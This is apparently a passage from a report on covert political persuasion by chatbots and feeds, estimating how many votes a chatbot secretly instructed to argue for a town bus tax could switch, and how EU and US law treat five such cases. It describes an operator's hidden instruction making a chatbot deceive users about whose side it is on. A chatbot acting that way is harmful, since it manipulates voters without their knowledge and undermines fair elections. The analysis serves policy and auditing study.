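Reach is the share of opponents who use this chatbot. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey that NPR cites. If opponents use them at the same rate, a company with half of the market would reach about 25 per cent of opponents.

Exposure is the share of those users who hear the chatbot argue for the buses before the vote. The example uses 20 per cent, well below the 51 points in the UBI experiment, because a bus tax comes up less often than money and work, and the operator may not want to redesign the home page.

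Effect is the chance that an opponent who hears the argument switches. The hidden arguments raised support for the $1,500 payment by 1 percentage point across the whole group, or about 2 points among the people they reached, so the example uses an effect of 2 per cent.

The result is 5,050 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.02, or about 5 votes, and the measure still loses. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

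| Assumption | Value used | Range tried | Votes switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 25% | 10% to 50% | 2 to 10 |
| Exposure | 20% | 5% to 50% | 1 to 13 |
| Effect | 2% | 0% to 21% | 0 to 53 |

The result depends mainly on the size of the effect on each person. The measure passes only when that effect is at the top of its range, the 21-point shift after the open conversation. That figure is generous, because people answered immediately after the conversation and opponents of UBI moved only about half as far as supporters. Even with reach and exposure both at 50 per cent, passing remarks would switch only about 25 votes.

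The pilot study gives a value between the two. A shift of 0.17 SD is about 8 percentage points on an evenly split question. If the 20 per cent of users in the example asked about the bus tax themselves and had a full conversation about it, about 20 opponents would switch. The operator would need roughly two and a half times as many users to ask. The operator has more to gain from waiting for people to bring up the tax, as the voter in case 2 does, than from steering conversations about holidays towards it.

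These figures are all imprecise. Given the uncertainty in the UBI experiment alone, the hidden arguments could do anything from winning over 18 opponents to putting off about 8 people. The calculation also assumes that nobody discovers the instruction. If people did, the town could turn against the measure.

### Small effects under one owner

Five votes in 10,000 is a tiny effect, but it could decide a very close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. Five switched votes per 10,000 would have been about 3,000 in Florida. Velez and colleagues expect hidden persuasion to be weaker in a prominent election, but even a tenth as many switches, 300, would have changed the margin by 600, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

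Most elections are not that close, and an operator seldom knows in advance which ones will be. A chatbot company can get around this by trying to influence many elections at once, since adding a town to the instruction takes almost no effort. If one local tax measure in a hundred were close enough for the chatbot to decide it, an operator who secretly backed 200 of them could expect to change two results without knowing in advance which two.

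Velez and colleagues compare the size of the effect they found to that of campaign advertisements, which researchers also describe as small. But when one side buys advertisements, the other side can see them and buy its own, so much of the effect cancels out. Opponents of the bus measure can't see a chatbot's secret instruction or buy space in it to respond. A rival company's chatbot might lean the other way, but then two companies would be competing to influence the vote without the residents' knowledge.

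A shift this small would also be almost impossible to find by studying voters. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point on an evenly split question, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. Studying the chatbot is easier, because it can persuade people only through what it writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask it the same questions at regular intervals and check whether the answers have become more political.

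## Where the law draws the line

Even if auditors catch the chatbot in case 2 arguing for the bus tax, nobody can punish its operator unless he has broken a law. The European Union bans some manipulative AI and makes the largest platforms look for risks to public debate. American courts have distinguished persuasion from coercion for sixty years, but they do so to restrain governments, and they treat much of what a platform's owner does to its feed as free speech.

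### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It makes it illegal to supply or use an AI system if:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
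- this causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator has to establish every condition of the ban and a plausible causal link between them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recommend reading the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

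Subliminal techniques work without the target's awareness, much like manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it. The European Commission gives the example of images flashed too quickly to notice. It also lists "misdirection", drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. An owner who buries the case against the bus tax does something similar, although every ranking draws attention away from whatever it puts last.

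Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine people's autonomy, typically by exploiting their biases or weaknesses. A technique can count as manipulative even if people notice it but cannot resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. EU consumer law already recognises that accurate information can mislead through its presentation, so a chatbot that leads people to a false conclusion using only true statements might also count as deceptive.

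The Commission's first draft of the Act mentioned only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Legislators evidently did not want the ban to depend entirely on concealment.

Despite the word "purposefully", nobody has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission points out that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation scored well in training. But the Commission would excuse incidental manipulation if the developer took suitable precautions. This resembles the view that designers are at fault when they are reckless. The Commission may also exempt a chatbot that gets facts wrong by accident, provided the developer warned users, added safeguards and did not intend the chatbot for sensitive settings such as elections.

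### Lawful persuasion

The guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which the Act does not prohibit. A persuasive system gives people relevant and accurate information, discloses its purpose, and helps them evaluate what they are told. Lawful persuasion is broader than rational persuasion because it can also appeal to emotions. Consent matters too, and the Commission says that a language-learning app could use subliminal techniques on users who had freely agreed to them.

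This description draws on several theories at once. In it, the Commission says that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. That contrast may help to identify a dishonest salesman, but it suits politics badly. A campaigner can openly and honestly ask a driver to pay for buses she will never use, and the fact that she ends up poorer does not make this manipulation.

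The guidelines also leave a gap between persuasion and manipulation. A feed that ranks posts for engagement doesn't explain why the voter sees so many posts about buses, so it doesn't fit the Commission's idea of persuasion. If it also uses no manipulative technique, it is legal under Article 5(1)(a), because the ban applies only to systems that meet all of its conditions.

### Is a changed belief distorted behaviour?

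The Act bans distorting a person's behaviour, and someone can change her mind about a bus tax without doing anything. The European Commission says that distortion can include interference with "opinion- and belief-formation", but the ban still applies only if the person takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Voting is plainly a decision, but it is much less clear that a voter has taken one if she comes to like the tax and never votes or speaks about it.

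The influence must also be more than minor. Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, and a likely effect is enough. The hidden arguments about universal basic income changed people's opinions only slightly, so an operator could argue that the average user would have made the same decision without them.

A regulator could reply that the voter's ability to make an informed decision depends on what she knows, not on how far her opinion moves. The Commission says that an informed decision requires understanding the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour, and in case 2 she does not know that the chatbot is arguing with her. This is a good answer on impairment, but it does not show that she would otherwise have voted differently. If only one user in fifty switches, most would have voted the same way anyway. The Act mentions distorting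 the behaviour of "a group of persons", so a court might accept that a town can be a victim even though its individual residents are not, but no court has yet ruled this way.

Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It accepts that wider harm to society can add to these and that the number of people affected matters, but it also says the effect on each individual must be significant. A slightly higher sales tax is not a significant financial loss for most people. The town has lost a fair vote, but that loss does not fit easily into a list of harms to individuals. The result would be different if a chatbot talked someone into political violence. One of the guidelines' examples is a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent and pushes them towards extremism.

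Article 5(1)(a) therefore suits what Benn and Lazar call interactional complaints much better than their structural complaint about a company's power over the public.

### Risks to elections and rules on advertisements

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, comes closer to addressing the structural complaint. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including harm to civic discourse and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The first official report on these risks was published in November 2025. According to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, civic discourse and elections are one of its four main areas. Companies must also consider how their ranking systems contribute to the risks. These duties apply without proof that a particular user was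 misled or that anyone meant to mislead her.

This covers an accidental slant, as in case 3, but the duty is vague. The DSA doesn't require a balanced feed or set a limit on how far a feed may lean before the platform has to act. The duty applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine, or qualifies as one itself.

The DSA has more specific rules on ranking. Platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer at least one feed not based on a profile of the user. Judging by the experiments on Facebook and X, this option will have little political effect.

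A separate regulation on political advertising took full effect in October 2025. According to the European Commission's summary, anyone who runs a political advertisement online must label it as political, and may target it only with data that people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. Advertisers may not profile people using especially sensitive data, which in EU law includes political opinions and religion. These rules would make it much harder for a candidate to show each voter only the arguments likely to convince that voter. Google and Meta blamed the regulation when they stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in 2025.

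The regulation has less to say about ordinary posts. The owner in case 4 is boosting what residents wrote for nothing, which is not advertising in the usual sense. (The legal definition does include some in-house campaigning, so a regulator could try to argue that the boost counts.)

### What European regulators have done so far

By December 2026, European regulators had found it easier to act on faulty disclosures than on political influence. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaching transparency duties. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and that its archive of advertisements was unreliable. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026 (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026).

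Cases about the content of feeds have gone more slowly. An investigation of X's recommendations began in December 2023. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in January 2026 that it would be extended, and opened a new inquiry into Grok. The most political case concerns TikTok and Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission began investigating after the first round, when Romanian authorities reported large disinformation campaigns and the use of bots. The Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence in October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

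Meanwhile, the European Commission has moved ahead on other harms. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (November 2026) concerns "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 2026) concerns scam advertisements. A regulator can count scams and trace the money, but to show that a feed changed an election, it would need something like the experiments on X, and even those left wide margins of error.

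Enforcement of the AI Act has barely begun. National authorities handle much of it, but 高 reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was. The first enforcement test concerns incidents at AI companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Amendments have added new bans to Article 5, in force since 2 December 2026, but they target sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

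The newer rule most relevant to case 2 is a duty to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. It is one of the transparency requirements that took effect in August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The voter in case 2 already knows the chatbot is an AI, but she is mistaken about whose side it is on, and telling her it is an AI does not correct that mistake.

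### When American officials lean on a platform

In the United States, the First Amendment stops governments from suppressing speech. Courts therefore have to decide whether an official who asks a private company to drop something is persuading the company or coercing it.

The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that pressed distributors not to carry books it considered objectionable. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the Supreme Court found its conduct unconstitutional. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, quotes the judgment's warning against suppressing speech through legal threats and "other means of coercion, persuasion, and intimidation". Persuasion is no longer forbidden. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, cites a 2023 appeal ruling that treats coercion as unconstitutional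 but leaves governments free to persuade.

The Supreme Court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. The justices unanimously let the case proceed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "can share her views freely and criticize particular beliefs" but cannot use state power to punish or suppress views she dislikes (quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling*, 2024). The Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* explains the underlying principle that officials may not get a private company to do what the Constitution forbids them to do themselves.

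The legal question is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Many courts consider four things:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether she has regulatory authority over the company;
- whether the company took her message as a threat;
- whether she mentioned adverse consequences.

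The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* notes that none of these factors is decisive. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately about courts' reliance on the list, according to SCOTUSblog. He regarded the factors only as guides to whether there was a threat.

The test is close to Nozick's analysis of coercion, but it avoids his problem of choosing a baseline. Vullo had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it dropped gun groups. This looks like an offer if the baseline is strict enforcement, but like a threat if it is fair enforcement. The Court said either could be coercive. That makes sense for regulators, who should not trade leniency for silence, but it would be too strict for ordinary bargaining between private people.

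The test has no category for manipulation. An official who invented a foreign plot to get a platform to delete posts would have deceived it without threatening it, which the test would seem to allow. A plaintiff who meets the test may also fail to recover damages. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because earlier cases had not clearly enough established that conduct like hers was unlawful.

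*Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, brought the issue to social media. Missouri, Louisiana and several users accused federal officials of coercing platforms into removing posts about Covid-19, election fraud and other subjects, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press recounts. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms. The plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the removals, or that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. That is hard to prove because users can rarely find out who wanted their posts removed.

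To settle the case, the Justice Department agreed in March 2026 to an order that stops the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from coercing platforms to remove content, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that the order protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states. Agencies can still tell a platform that a post is wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat.

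All of these cases concern officials pressing private businesses (book distributors, insurers or platforms) to act against someone else's speech, not influence on the people who read or hear that speech. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* did argue that they had lost the chance to read other users' posts, but the Court called that theory "startlingly broad" because it would let nearly any user sue over the removal of someone else's words.

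### A slanted feed as free speech

American law also protects platforms from governments that want to correct their feeds. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. But the majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

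The majority did not apply this reasoning to feeds that respond only to how users behave and apply no standards of their own. An engagement-ranked feed like the one in case 3 comes close to that description. The owner's secret boost in case 4 has a better claim to protection because it expresses his opinion about the buses. However, the boost is worse than the accidental slant under most theories of manipulation.

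Manipulating a feed secretly may not change how the law treats it. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government had argued partly that China could covertly manipulate the feed, but the Court relied on the risk to users' data instead. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He has a point, because editors seldom explain why they dropped a story, though their readers at least know that there is an editor.

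Requiring platforms to explain their content policies is also difficult. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a Californian law that made them report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right not to be manipulated. He describes manipulation as a kind of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberate choice. Trickery doesn't always involve a lie, so the right would cover some conduct that fraud law misses.

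Sunstein's clearest examples come from commerce. A company that makes a subscription easy to start and almost impossible to cancel takes people's money without their real consent, which he compares to theft. He has warned that a general ban on manipulation would be vague and could outlaw too much, and he prefers to begin with specific practices like this one.

Extending the right to politics would be much riskier. Unlike a customer who can point to the money she lost, a voter would have to show what she would otherwise have believed. The officials who enforced the right would often have a stake in the outcome. The "Daisy" advertisement played on the fear of nuclear war, and a government that could have banned it as manipulation could also have banned honest warnings about its own policies. American courts are unlikely to allow such an extension. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law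 that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal, and a law that punished someone for choosing true posts unfairly would be harder to defend.

The objection is weaker against a narrow rule about products. Governments can punish companies for misleading customers about what they sell. If a company advertises its chatbot as impartial and secretly tells it to support a tax, a court can compare the advertisement with the system prompt without deciding whether the tax is a good idea. The company might reply that the chatbot's answers are the company's own protected speech. Courts haven't settled that question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's words as speech.

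### The five cases under both systems

The table assumes that the platform is large enough for the DSA's strictest duties and that no government is involved.

| Case | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Argument she asked for | Lawful | Lawful |
| 2. Secret instruction to the chatbot | Probably a banned technique, but significant harm is hard to show | No specific ban; possibly deceptive marketing |
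| 3. Feed ranked for engagement | Lawful if the platform assesses and reduces the risks | Lawful; unclear whether the ranking is protected speech |
| 4. Owner's secret boost | Probably breaks the duty to explain the ranking | Probably protected speech |
| 5. Threat to close the account | Open to challenge under the DSA | Usually lawful |

The owner in case 4 is in legal trouble in Europe mainly because he didn't disclose the boost. Support for the measure has become one of the main criteria in his ranking, which he has to disclose. If he disclosed it, he would still have to address the risk to the referendum, but a regulator would find it harder to make a case against him. In the United States, the Supreme Court has protected companies' right to spend money on ballot measures since 1978, so the owner could also defend the boost as campaigning. State rules on reporting campaign spending might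 apply to him, though legislators wrote most of them with payments in mind.

In case 5, the DSA requires the platform to respect users' freedom of expression when it enforces its rules, to give reasons for closing an account, and to hear complaints. This gives the voter some claim to keep her account, which she needs for the threat to count as coercion on Wertheimer's moral baseline. American law gives her a much weaker claim. The First Amendment would stop a city from making her post in favour of the buses, but it does not bind a private company. Some states, including California, forbid employers to control their workers' politics, but those laws do not cover her as a user of the platform.

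The American test would apply if the town's mayor told the platform that it would lose a city contract unless it removed posts against the measure. The shopkeeper could sue if he could show that the platform removed his posts because of the mayor's message, but the voter who never got to read them probably could not.
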